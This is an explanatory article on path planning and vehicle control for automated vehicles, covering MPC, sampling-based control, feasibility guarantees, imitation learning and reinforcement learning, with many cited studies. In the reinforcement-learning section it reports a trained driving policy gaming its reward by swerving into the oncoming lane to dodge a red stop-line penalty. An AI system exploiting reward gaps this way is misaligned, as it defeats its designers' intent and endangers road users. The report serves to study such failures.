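# Can learned or optimisation-based path planning and vehicle control be deployed safely outside the lab?

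## What do planning and control do, and what counts as evidence outside the lab?

Path planning and vehicle control turn an automated vehicle's view of its surroundings into movement. The planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. The controller is the software that turns this plan into steering, braking and throttle commands. Cars, delivery robots, drones, aircraft and rovers all need both. Engineers can build them with numerical optimisation, where a computer searches for the best plan within physical and safety limits. They can also use machine learning, where a neural network learns to drive from recorded examples or from practice in simulation. Some systems combine the two. A method that works in the laboratory may still fail on a public road, because the vehicle, the road and the other people on it never quite match what the designers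 assumed.

### Passing a parked van

A car is driving at 50 km/h along a two-way street where a delivery van has stopped half in the lane. To get past, the car has to move out towards oncoming traffic and then back in. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a convenient example of how software handles this manoeuvre, because its developers publish what each component passes to the next.

Perception comes first. In *4DLidarOpen*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic in Beijing with a test car that scans its surroundings with lidar (laser ranging) 10 times a second and with cameras 20 times a second. Perception software reduces this data to a list of objects, a grid of occupied and hidden areas, and the state of any traffic lights. The hidden areas matter because a pedestrian could step out from behind the van. Meanwhile, localisation software estimates the car's own position,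 speed and acceleration, and a stored map supplies the lanes and traffic rules. Prediction software then estimates where other road users will be in a few seconds, including whether the van will stay put and whether an oncoming cyclist will reach the gap first.

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into three layers. Route planning picks the streets, and the van doesn't affect that choice. Behaviour planning decides whether to wait or go round. Trajectory planning works out the exact motion. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, the behaviour layer gives the motion layer a rough path, with points about a metre apart, and the edges of the area where the car may drive. The motion layer turns this into a trajectory, usually 10 seconds long in steps of 0.1 seconds, with a position, speed and acceleration at each step. At 50 km/h, that trajectory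 covers nearly 140 m, well past the van. A separate validation module checks the trajectory before the controller gets it.

The controller compares the trajectory with the car's actual position. Autoware's *Control component design* uses model predictive control (MPC) for steering by default, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over a short future horizon and applies only the first command. A simpler PID controller handles speed, correcting an error according to its size, running total and rate of change. The output is a target wheel angle and turning rate, plus a target speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). A gate limits abnormal values such as a sudden swerve, and an adapter translates the acceleration into pedal positions for the particular car. *The Autonomous Software Stack of the FRED-003C* (2025) describes a driverless race car that divides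 these tasks in much the same way.

These stages run at different speeds. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured an average total latency of about 122 milliseconds, or roughly eight cycles a second, on a full-size vehicle running Autoware. The learned planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) runs at 20 Hz, or 10 Hz when it also produces reasoning in words. Controllers are usually faster. The controller on the test vehicle in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) acts every 10 milliseconds, using the newest plan available.

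Late plans are dangerous because the car keeps moving. At 50 km/h it covers 1.4 m in a tenth of a second and 14 m in a full second, by which time it may be alongside the van. *SWIFT* (2026) measured the effect of delay in one experiment using the CARLA driving simulator. The simulated car kept following its previous commands until each new one took effect. In 660 attempts at each setting, it completed 372 routes with no delay, 344 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 110 with 500 and 6 with 1,000. The delay also determined how often the planner could make a decision, so the experiment does not separate the effects of late commands from those of infrequent ones.

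Tests in *Beyond Planning* (2026) suggest that much of the harm from slow perception comes from holding commands fixed between updates. With perception slowed to 5 Hz, driving collapsed when the car held each command until the next update, but the driving score hardly changed when a fast control path kept correcting the command in between. These corrections help with the car's own motion, but they can't account for a pedestrian whom perception has not yet detected.

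### State, cost, policy and the other terms

A vehicle's *state* is the set of numbers that describes it at one instant, such as position, heading and speed. A *command* is something the software can set, such as steering angle or acceleration. A *model* is an equation that predicts the next state from the present state and a command. *Constraints* are limits that a plan must respect, such as the maximum steering angle and the need to keep the car's outline clear of the van. The *cost* is a number that adds up a plan's penalties for things that are undesirable but allowed, such as lost time and harsh braking, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total. *Feedback* means measuring what happened and correcting for it. If a gust pushes the car 20 cm towards the van, feedback adjusts the next steering command to reduce that error. A *policy* is a rule, usually a trained neural network,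 that maps what the vehicle observes to a plan or a command.

An optimising planner searches for a path during the drive. When the van appears, the planner looks for a path round it that scores well on its objective, then searches again a fraction of a second later with fresh measurements. If an engineer requires a wider gap beside parked vehicles, the next plan can respect it. With a learned policy, most of the searching happened earlier, when developers adjusted the network to copy expert drivers (imitation learning) or to collect reward by trial and error (reinforcement learning). On the road, the network only has to compute an output from what it observes. It can reproduce driving habits that nobody managed to write into an objective, but engineers have to test it to find out how wide a gap it will leave beside a van.

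Many vehicles combine learning with rule-based or optimising methods. Hu and colleagues found that developers mostly use learning for the higher-level choices and keep the other methods underneath as a safety layer. In Autoware 2.0, a user can replace the rule-based planner with a learned one, and the same validation module still checks the output.

Developers train an *end-to-end system* as a whole to turn sensor data into a plan or command. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by the aim of the training. Such a system often still contains recognisable parts, which may include object lists, occupancy grids or safety filters, and most recent ones output a trajectory that a controller must then follow. Readers can therefore infer little about which software steered a car from the description "AI-driven".

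### Automation levels and the operational design domain

The usual terms for who is responsible for the driving come from SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while a human watches the road, supervises and takes over when necessary. If the car starts to pull out in front of the cyclist, the human must stop it. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system does all of the driving and handles its own failures, for instance by pulling over, without relying on a human to step in. Božović's *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation* (2026) treats Waymo's cars as the current example of Level 4.

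Level 4 applies only within the *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the makers designed the system for. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Level 5 would have no such limits.

The SAE levels describe how driving roles are divided between a human and an automated system, so a vehicle's level is not evidence of how well it drives. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International states that empirical testing cannot provide the answers needed to assign it. A Level 4 shuttle on an empty campus may face a far easier task than a Level 2 car on a city ring road.

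### Six kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence about driving can be roughly ranked by their relevance to public roads. The least relevant is the *open-loop test*, in which researchers play recorded driving to a planner and measure how far its plans lie from what the human driver did. This test is easy to run and repeat, but the planner never controls the car. If its plan drifts 30 cm towards a van, the next frame still comes from where the human drove, so the error doesn't carry over.

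*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch, 2026) shows how little a planner's distance from the human path can reveal about how well it drives. It compares published results for planners tested both open-loop, against recorded human driving, and closed-loop, in simulation. Across seven methods, the rank correlation between distance from the human path and simulated driving score was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect prediction. With so few methods, that is indistinguishable from no relation. The planner closest to the human path, UniAD, had the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score, which counts collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, predicted the simulated driving score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. Eight is still a small sample, and both comparisons were with simulated rather than real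 driving.

In *closed-loop simulation*, the vehicle follows the planner's output, so errors can build up and the planner has to recover from them. Simulation also reveals trade-offs that replay hides. *WorkIng* (2026), which presents a dataset of highway work zones, tested two planners in CARLA. Their overall scores differed by only 0.02, but one planner got further by driving more aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions. Replay could not have shown this difference, because the recording fixes the car's progress.

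Simulated road users may react unrealistically, as *DriveE2E* (2025) warns. Its alternative is to replay real trajectories for the other traffic, which then does not react to the vehicle at all. A driving score is also not a safety rating. Wang and colleagues attributed the poor result of one planner, SafeDrive, to penalties for slow driving, although it had the best collision score of the eight planners on the open-loop test.

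A *small-scale vehicle* adds real sensors, motors, delays and floors, but some of these differ from what a car has. For example, Autoware runs on both a Lexus and the RoboRacer, a miniature race car, but it controls the Lexus through the accelerator and brake pedals and the RoboRacer by setting the speed of its electric motor. The difference in driving speed matters even more. The delivery robot in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) updates its plan five times a second and never exceeds 0.5 m/s. Braking at 1 m/s², it would stop within about 13 cm, so a planning error that would make a car hit the van might only scuff the robot's bumper.

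A *full-size vehicle on a closed track* has the same mass, tyres, brakes and actuators as one on the road, so engineers can find out whether parts that passed separate tests work together at speed. The engineering handbook page *V&V of Planning, Decision-Making, and Control* describes the typical failure, in which a planner that is correct as software still produces unsafe motion because its information is stale or because the controller cannot follow the path within the vehicle's physical limits. Track tests only cover hazards that someone thought to stage.

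A test can be undemanding even when the vehicle is large. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* tested a real vehicle that followed plans from a learned planner, which typically arrived 1.5 seconds after the camera image. The researchers capped the speed at 5.4 km/h, gave each of two controllers two runs, and had people take over when needed. During a 1.5-second delay, the vehicle moves a little over 2 m at that speed, but it would move 21 m at 50 km/h. The test is therefore good evidence about timing on real hardware but very little evidence about driving in traffic.

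*Supervised public driving* tests the software in real traffic, including unusual situations, with a human supervisor to catch mistakes. The results are hard to interpret because a trip without a crash depends on both the software and the supervisor, and when the supervisor brakes, nobody can be certain what the car would have done otherwise.

A *driverless public service* has no one in the driver's seat to correct a mistake. Its outcomes on real streets, with real passengers, are the most direct evidence of whether a deployment is safe. Remote staff may still help. Under SAE International's definition of *remote assistance*, they can send a stuck car a new path round a construction site, but the car's own system does the driving. But the evidence covers only the places and conditions the operator chose, and serious crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes a great many miles.

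This order reflects the relevance of the evidence, not how carefully the work was done. For a specific question, such as how much delay a planner tolerates, 660 simulated attempts can be more informative than four runs of a real car.

### A method is not a service

A difficulty throughout this subject is that crash records describe a whole service, while research papers describe a method. The service includes the planner, the controller, the sensors, the maps, the limits of the ODD and many people. Among the fleet operations for driverless vehicles, SAE International lists checking that each vehicle is ready for the road, dispatching it, authorising trips, managing emergencies, arranging remote assistance, dealing with the police, and repairs.

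If a fleet goes a year without hitting a parked van, the planner may be excellent. Or perhaps the lidar detects vans very early, the company keeps its cars off the narrowest streets, or remote staff resolve the awkward cases. The crash record alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, so it cannot show that MPC or imitation learning is safe. Similarly, we cannot tell whether the planner caused a crash until someone investigates it.

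The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in research. Guan and colleagues argue that a learned planner's closed-loop behaviour often depends as much on its controller, safety wrapper and error recovery as on the network, so a good controller can make a weak policy perform well.

Their survey also gives an idea of the gap between the two bodies of evidence. It lists 20 representative end-to-end methods and benchmarks, with the type of evaluation used for each. Only PilotNet, from 2016, has evidence from driving on a real road; the rest rely on simulation, recorded data or internal tests. The survey left out purely proprietary systems whose makers had published too little for a comparison. A commercial fleet can therefore build up a long public record on the road without outsiders being able to tell which planning method produced it.

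## How does optimisation-based planning and control work, and what do its guarantees assume?

Outsiders can examine optimisation-based methods more easily than a fleet's crash record, because engineers have to write down the vehicle's goals and limits. The leading method is model predictive control (MPC), which Autoware uses for steering. Researchers can prove that an MPC controller will keep a vehicle within its limits indefinitely if certain assumptions hold, but real roads do not always satisfy those assumptions.

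### The MPC problem

MPC divides the near future into N short steps, which together form the *horizon*. The state at step k is x(k) and the command is u(k). Gadgil and Tomar (2026), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles*, set out the standard problem for a road vehicle. In slightly simplified notation, the controller chooses the commands u(0) to u(N−1) that

minimise J = ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + ℓ(x(1), u(1)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N))

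subject to x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), with every x(k) in X and every u(k) in U,

starting from the measured state x(0).

The *stage cost* ℓ penalises each step for distance from the reference path and for large commands, usually as weighted squares. The *terminal cost* V penalises the last state, which partly makes up for leaving out everything beyond the horizon. The function f is the motion model. The set X contains the allowed states, such as positions inside the lane and clear of obstacles, and U contains the commands that the steering, motor and brakes can carry out. The controller applies the first command, u(0), then measures the new state and solves the problem again.

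A common choice for f treats the car as a bicycle, with one wheel at each end. In a step of length Δt, the heading changes by (v/L) tan(δ) Δt, where v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the steering angle. If L is 2.7 m and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, holding the front wheels at 1° for a second turns the car by about 5° and moves it about 0.6 m sideways. This model ignores tyre slip, which matters more in hard manoeuvres.

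Suppose the car is keeping to its lane at 50 km/h when the parked van appears 28 m ahead. The simulated race-car controller in *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann, 2026) looks ahead 36 steps of 67 milliseconds, or about 2.4 seconds, which would cover 33 m at this speed. The cycle begins with a measurement, which might put the car 10 cm to the right of the lane centre. The solver starts from the previous cycle's plan, which goes straight ahead, and the model predicts a collision with the van near step 30. The solver changes the steering commands and predicts again, repeating this until the path clears the van. Among the paths that do, the cost function favours one with little steering and a prompt return to the lane centre.

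The result is 36 commands, but the car carries out only one. It steers slightly left for 67 milliseconds and travels about 0.9 m before the next cycle begins.

The manoeuvre an optimiser chooses depends heavily on the weights in its objective function. In *Dodging the Moose*, Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) consider a car travelling at 5 m/s towards an obstacle 1 m wide and 1 m ahead. With equal weights on clearance, stability, keeping speed and gentle steering, the optimal manoeuvre was no braking and 53% of the maximum steering rate. When they doubled the weight on clearance and reduced the weights on speed and steering, it became full steering and 35% of maximum braking.

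Badly tuned cost-function weights can cause a failure even when the motion model is good. *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes an off-road robot whose plans began to cut inside the line it was supposed to follow. The robot tracked those plans accurately for two seconds, until a person took over because it was getting too close to dense vegetation. The researchers traced the fault to how the cost function was tuned.

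### Why obstacles make the problem hard

An optimisation problem is *convex* if any blend of two allowed plans is also allowed and the cost is bowl-shaped. A solver that keeps lowering the cost will then reach the best plan. Obstacles break the first condition. A car can safely stop behind a van or swing fully out around it, but the average of those two plans pulls halfway out and hits the van's rear corner.

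Most MPC software uses gradients to work out which small changes to the plan would lower the cost. Sequential quadratic programming (SQP), a common technique, replaces the real problem with a simpler one close to the current guess, solves that, and repeats. It can settle in a *local minimum*, a plan that no small change improves although a very different plan would be better. In simulations reported in *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026), an SQP controller in a cluttered space reached its goal in 26% of runs and collided in 71%. Two controllers that combined random sampling with a safeguard had no collisions and reached the goal in 91% and 96% of runs. The SQP controller penalised collisions rather than forbidding them, so its results apply to that setup and not to gradient methods in general.

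Engineers can avoid some local minima by making major choices, such as which side of an obstacle to pass on, before the solver starts. The controller in *A Safe Control Architecture Based on Robust Model Predictive Control* (2022) chooses a side based on the obstacle's size and position, then optimises only for that side. A well-designed optimisation problem can also make it possible to get through layouts that create local minima. In *An MPC framework for efficient navigation of mobile robots in cluttered environments* (2025), a 1:28-scale car got round one such layout, an arc of ten obstacles, while updating its commands every 50 milliseconds.

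### When the solver finds no plan in time

Solvers must finish by a deadline, so engineers usually stop them early. In *Semi-Infinite Programming for Collision-Avoidance in Optimal and Model Predictive Control*, Gao, Messerer and colleagues (2025) drove an indoor robot with a 50-millisecond cycle and allowed the solver five or six rounds of improvement. In offline tests, five rounds brought roughly 92% of the problems within a millimetre of satisfying the distance limits. On the robot, the median computing time was 13 milliseconds, or 19 milliseconds for a version that allowed for uncertainty. Most solutions arrived within 50 milliseconds, and when one didn't, the software waited for it. Bongard and colleagues run only one round per cycle and continue from its result in the next cycle.

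Small computers may not manage even that. In *Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car* (2024), a nonlinear MPC controller could not complete laps on a miniature race car. It reached 10 Hz only by using all the computing power the car needed to estimate its position.

To keep the problem solvable, engineers often use *soft constraints*, which let the car cross a line by a distance s, called a slack variable, but add a heavy penalty on s to the cost. Gao and colleagues note that if the penalty is large enough and some plan respects every limit, the answer is the same as with hard limits, which forbid any crossing. If no such plan exists, the solver returns one that keeps the violation small. A violation of ten centimetres may be harmless at a lane marking but would mean a crash if it took the car into the van. The solver reports a solution in both cases, so other software has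 to check the size of s.

Another fallback is to keep following the previous plan, which still contains more than two seconds of commands. This works well if the new solution is late, but if an obstacle has just appeared, the old plan may run straight into it. The old plan is then also a poor starting guess for the solver, as Gharavi and colleagues found with a 925 kg electric car. The car met sudden obstacles at 5 to 7 m/s, with a planner that updated five times a second and was limited to ten iterations. At the lower speeds, MPC tended to steer too hard, close to the steering limits. In the hardest case, the car was 1.4 seconds from impact and needed about 95% of the sideways movement that full steering could provide. MPC found no workable plan, but a simple pre-computed rule that steers to the side as fast as possible got the car past the obstacle.

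The last resort is an emergency stop, which needs space. Braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h takes about 16 m, and the car must still steer while it slows. Bongard and colleagues therefore cap the speed at the end of every plan, so that the car can always switch to an emergency trajectory from there. Stopping halfway past the van would leave the car facing oncoming traffic, so the planner has to make sure there is a safe place to stop before the car pulls out.

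### Random sampling as an alternative

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) solves the same kind of problem without gradients. Poyrazoglu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe its steps in *Uncertainty Guided Exploratory Trajectory Optimization for Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*. The controller creates hundreds or thousands of variations of the previous plan by adding random noise to its commands. It runs each variation through the motion model to calculate its total cost J. It then weights each variation by exp(−J/λ) and adds the weighted average of the noise to the previous plan. The vehicle applies the first command of this new plan, and the process repeats.

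The constant λ, called the temperature, determines how strongly the average favours low-cost plans. If three plans have costs of 1, 2 and 5 and λ is 1, they receive about 72%, 27% and 1% of the total weight. If λ is 0.1, the lowest-cost plan receives almost all the weight.

MPPI only needs to calculate each plan's cost, so that cost can contain sudden jumps, such as a penalty of 1,000 for touching an obstacle. A graphics processor can evaluate the plans in parallel. The penalty discourages collisions but doesn't rule them out, so plain MPPI can't guarantee that the vehicle will avoid them.

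Averaging can also bring back the problem of the van's rear corner. If some good variations stop behind the van and others go round it, their weighted average may do neither. *Sampling-Based Control via Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport* (2026) attributes MPPI's difficulties in simulations of a car among dense obstacles to this effect. In those simulations, a method designed to keep the alternatives separate succeeded in 93.5% of trials.

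The variations also cluster around the old plan, so they may all miss the only way through. *C-Free-Uniform* (2025) measured this on simulated maps full of awkwardly shaped obstacles, where only 5.6% of MPPI's variations avoided a collision. With 128 variations, at least one reached the goal in 4.9% of attempts, and with 4,096 this rose to only 9.0%. When a neural network trained to spread the variations over free space was used, the figure was 43.8% with 128 variations.

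### Why a valid plan today should mean a valid plan tomorrow

A controller that finds a plan now could still drive into a position from which no plan exists. In a simulation in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024), the controller kept the vehicle within bounds over the planning horizon but placed no condition on where each plan ended. The vehicle reached a state near the edge from which nothing could keep it inside.

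*Recursive feasibility* rules this out, because it means that if the MPC problem has a solution at the start, it will have one at every later step. The usual proof requires every plan to end in a *terminal set*, a set of states in which a simple backup rule can keep the vehicle safe forever. For a car in a lane, being stopped behind the van with the brakes on is such a state, assuming that nothing drives into the car.

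At time t the solver finds commands u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1), which lead through the states x(1), x(2), …, x(N), and x(N) lies in the terminal set. The car applies u(0) and arrives at x(1). For its next N-step plan, the controller can keep the remaining commands u(1), …, u(N−1) and add one command from the backup rule. The remaining commands lead through states that the solver has already checked. The added command starts in the terminal set and, by the definition of that set, ends in it without breaking any limit. So at least one valid plan exists at time t+1. The solver may find a better one, but doesn't have to, and the same argument applies at every later step. *Embedded Hierarchical MPC for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) extends the proof to obstacles, using the fact that each point on the shifted path has already passed the obstacle check.

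The guarantee assumes that the car arrives at x(1) after applying u(0), which is true only if the model is exact. If a gust leaves it 20 cm from where the model predicted, the car starts the remaining commands from the wrong place and passes through states that nobody has checked. Even a small error can invalidate the guarantee, because optimal plans often run right along a limit. The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) notes that a slight change in the starting state can move the system out of the region where the problem has a solution.

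The surroundings must also behave as the proof assumes. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, a path that was clear at one time step may be blocked at the next. *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (2020) proves safety among uncertain obstacles, but only under five assumptions and from a starting point where the optimisation problem has a solution. The proof in *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (2018) covers a road of fixed curvature. With soft constraints, finding a solution no longer shows that the path is safe, because the problem permits violations and so has a solution even when every path leads to a collision.

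### Planning with a margin for error

Robust MPC assumes a limit on how wrong the model can be, rather than an exact model. One version, *tube MPC*, plans a path for an idealised car and uses a second rule to keep the real car close to that path. In *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the command is the planned command plus a gain K times the difference between the real and planned states. If every disturbance stays within an assumed range, that difference stays within a known set S. The real car then stays inside a tube around the planned path, and the controller tightens the limits on the plan by the width of the tube.

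A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side. If engineers can show that the tracking error never exceeds 0.3 m, the planner may use 0.6 m on each side and the real car will stay in the lane. The planner must also leave some of the steering range free for the correcting rule.

With this margin, the feasibility argument works again because the real car only has to arrive within the tube, not exactly at x(1). *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses such an argument for lane keeping, with a terminal set that the car cannot leave under any disturbance in the assumed range.

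If the true error reaches 1.0 m, perhaps on ice, the guarantee no longer holds, because the proof assumed a smaller error. A car whose plan uses the full 0.6 m would be 0.7 m over the line, and even one whose plan follows the exact centre would cross it by 0.1 m. Engineers could assume an error of 1.0 m instead, but that exceeds the 0.9 m available, so the planner would find no permitted path in an ordinary lane.

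Bongard and colleagues faced this trade-off in their simulated race car. They assumed that the tyres' peak sideways force was within 2.5% of the modelled value and that other forces stayed within 150 N, about the push of a 1% sideways slope on a 1,500 kg car. They kept the tyre range narrow because a wider one would have made the car too cautious. Their tube grows where tyre errors matter most and shrinks as feedback corrects them, so the car gives up little speed elsewhere. However, they simplified the vehicle equations to calculate the tube, checked part of the result on simulated trajectories, softened some limits and stopped the solver after one round. These steps are reasonable in a working controller, but each makes the proof apply less directly to the software.

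Gao and colleagues tested their robot's controller with and without a margin. They based the margin's size on the errors left over when they fitted the motion model to data. Over more than four minutes of driving with each controller, the version with the margin still broke its distance limits sometimes, but less often and by less than the version without it. One shortcut they acknowledge is that they selected the nearest obstacles without allowing for uncertainty in the robot's position.

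### Comparisons on real vehicles

Several teams have compared planners or controllers on real vehicles since 2025. Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026) ran the most carefully matched of these tests in *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*, using the same algorithms on a 1/10-scale car and in a simulated copy of its track.

| Source | Vehicle | Compared | Real runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
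| Poyrazoglu and colleagues | 1/5-scale truck | MPPI, and two versions with more varied samples | 5 each | MPPI 5 of 5; the others 0 of 5 |
| *C-Free-Uniform* | 1/5-scale car-like robot | Log-MPPI (MPPI with more varied noise), and two versions with learned sampling | 30 each | Log-MPPI 12 of 30; the others 2 of 30 |
| Gao and colleagues | Indoor robot | Their MPC, and three standard controllers | 5 per corridor width | Their MPC passed consistently; the others failed in narrow corridors |
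| Saeed and colleagues | 1/10-scale car | Two planners with three simple controllers | 30 in total | 0 of 30 counted runs |
| Gharavi and colleagues | 925 kg electric car | MPC, and MPC with a steering rule | A few examples | No rate given |

These are too few runs to show that the failure rate is low enough for road use. At 95% confidence, zero failures in five runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%, and zero in 30 with a rate of nearly 10%. Saeed and colleagues also repeated runs that had the wrong speed setting, poor position data or incomplete recordings, but don't report how many. Reaching the goal was also a lenient test, since one of their runs did so despite straying 0.55 m from its plan on a track with a median width of 0.67 m.

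The study's main result concerns how planners and controllers interact. It paired a planner that respects the car's turning circle, and one that doesn't, with each of three controllers that steer by simple geometry rather than optimisation. The six combinations ranked similarly for tracking accuracy and smoothness in simulation and on the real car, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.94. But the simulation badly underestimated the effect of changing the planner. In simulation, the choice of planner changed a measure of steering roughness by at most 0.03 rad/s². On the real car, the planner that respected the turning circle increased it by 0.14 to 0.84 rad/s², depending on the controller. The real car also went faster with that planner at the same commanded speed, whereas the simulator assumed perfect speed control.

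The three controllers needed less than half a millisecond per command on average, so computing delay hardly affected them. MPC is more exposed to delay. Saeed and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Kong and colleagues, in which controllers ranked differently in simulation and on a real 1/10-scale race car. Pure pursuit, a simple controller that steers towards a point further along the path, performed best on the real car, and Kong and colleagues blamed computing delays in the optimising controllers. *AROLA* (2026) reports a similar outcome from preparations for a 2025 miniature-car race. MPC tracked the path about as well as pure pursuit and drove more smoothly, but took 42 milliseconds per command, compared with 18 for pure pursuit. The team chose pure pursuit, which set the fastest laps.

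The only vehicle in these comparisons large enough to carry people was Gharavi and colleagues' electric car, which they tested only at speeds close to 25 km/h.

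## How do learned planners and controllers work?

A learned planner or controller relies on a neural network, whereas MPC relies on a motion model and a cost function that engineers write down. The network's parameters are numbers that determine how it turns an observation into a plan or a command. Developers set them by training the network with either examples of good driving or a reward for it.

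### Learning from human drivers

In imitation learning, developers record human drivers, cut the recordings into short samples and train a network to predict what the driver did next.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes PDM-Open, a small and simple example of a learned planner. It takes in the centreline of the lane to follow, as points a metre apart for 120 m, and the car's own motion over the past two seconds. It outputs 16 positions for the car, one for every half-second of the next eight seconds. It was trained on about 177,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of real driving that comes with a simulator.

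A *loss function* measures how far a prediction is from what the driver did. PDM-Open uses the L1 loss, which adds up absolute differences:

L = |p(1) − h(1)| + |p(2) − h(2)| + … + |p(16) − h(16)|

p(k) is the predicted position at step k and h(k) is the human driver's position. If the driver left a gap of 1.0 m beside the parked van and the network predicts 0.7 m, that step adds 0.3 to the loss. The training software calculates how each parameter affects the loss, changes all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times.

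A predicted gap of 1.3 m would also add 0.3 to the loss. The loss has no term for hitting the van, so an error towards the van adds no more than an equal error away from it. The network can learn any habit that is common in the recordings, good or bad, provided its input contains the information the habit depends on. PDM-Open receives no information about other road users, so it can learn how people follow a lane but not how they react to an oncoming cyclist.

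Human drivers also make different choices. If half wait behind the van and half go round it, a network that outputs a single plan may blend the two, as MPPI's averaging can. Newer planners based on *diffusion* refine random noise into a plan in several steps. Different starting noise can lead to different plans, some for waiting and some for going round.

### The nuPlan result of 2023

Although PDM-Open ignores traffic, it predicted human driving better than much more elaborate networks. Dauner and colleagues compared it with other planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios that has since become a standard benchmark. They used two scores, each running from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how close a plan stays to the human path over eight seconds. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds and loses points for faults such as colliding, leaving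 the road or making too little progress.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) was already more than twenty years old. It follows the lane centre and sets its acceleration with one formula:

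acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the gap it should keep, while a and δ are constants. On an empty road the car speeds up until v reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks towards s*, the last term grows and the car accelerates less, then brakes.

PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues built on IDM, combines five target speeds with three sideways positions to produce 15 candidate plans. It assumes other road users will keep their current speed and direction, simulates each candidate for four seconds and picks the one with the best score. If that plan would still lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, yet it beat every learned planner in the comparison by at least 20 points.

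PDM-Open failed because its small errors accumulated once it was in control. In one example, it was extrapolating its own errors within half a second and eventually left the road.

The test favoured rule-based planners in some ways. All planners received exact object positions and a detailed map, and PDM-Closed scored its candidates with a formula very similar to the benchmark's. The simulator's reactive traffic also used IDM. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan, acknowledges that this may have given the IDM planner an unfair advantage. The IDM traffic can't fully explain the rule-based planners' high scores, though, because PDM-Closed scored 93 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths.

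### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no human path to copy. At each step the policy chooses an action, the simulator moves the car, and the policy receives a reward r. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. Ten times a second, the policy picks one of 13 steering angles and one of seven accelerations. It receives a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches on the route. A collision subtracts C(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is at most 1. With C at 1, a crash at 10 m/s therefore subtracts 2, the reward for eight waypoints. Smaller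 terms discourage harsh acceleration and reward staying near the lane centre.

The policy learns by *exploration*. It assigns a probability to each action and at first chooses almost at random, so some simulated cars brake behind a stopped van while others hit it. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares the rewards that followed each action with the network's prediction. It then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than predicted, in small steps. This gives the policy plenty of experience of crashes, which recordings of careful drivers can't provide.

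The policy also learns to exploit gaps in the reward. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but in their simulator the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive around the line.

The reward also had no term for giving way at junctions. In each of 63 tests, two cars would collide unless one of them slowed down. None collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one test. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning the give-way rule, which could be dangerous among human drivers who expect others to follow it.

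### Self-play on a large scale

The Tartu policies learned through *self-play*, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles, so the traffic becomes more skilled as training continues. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used self-play on a far larger scale, with a simulator called Gigaflow that ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. In under ten days, on one machine with eight graphics processors, the policy drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, without using any human data.

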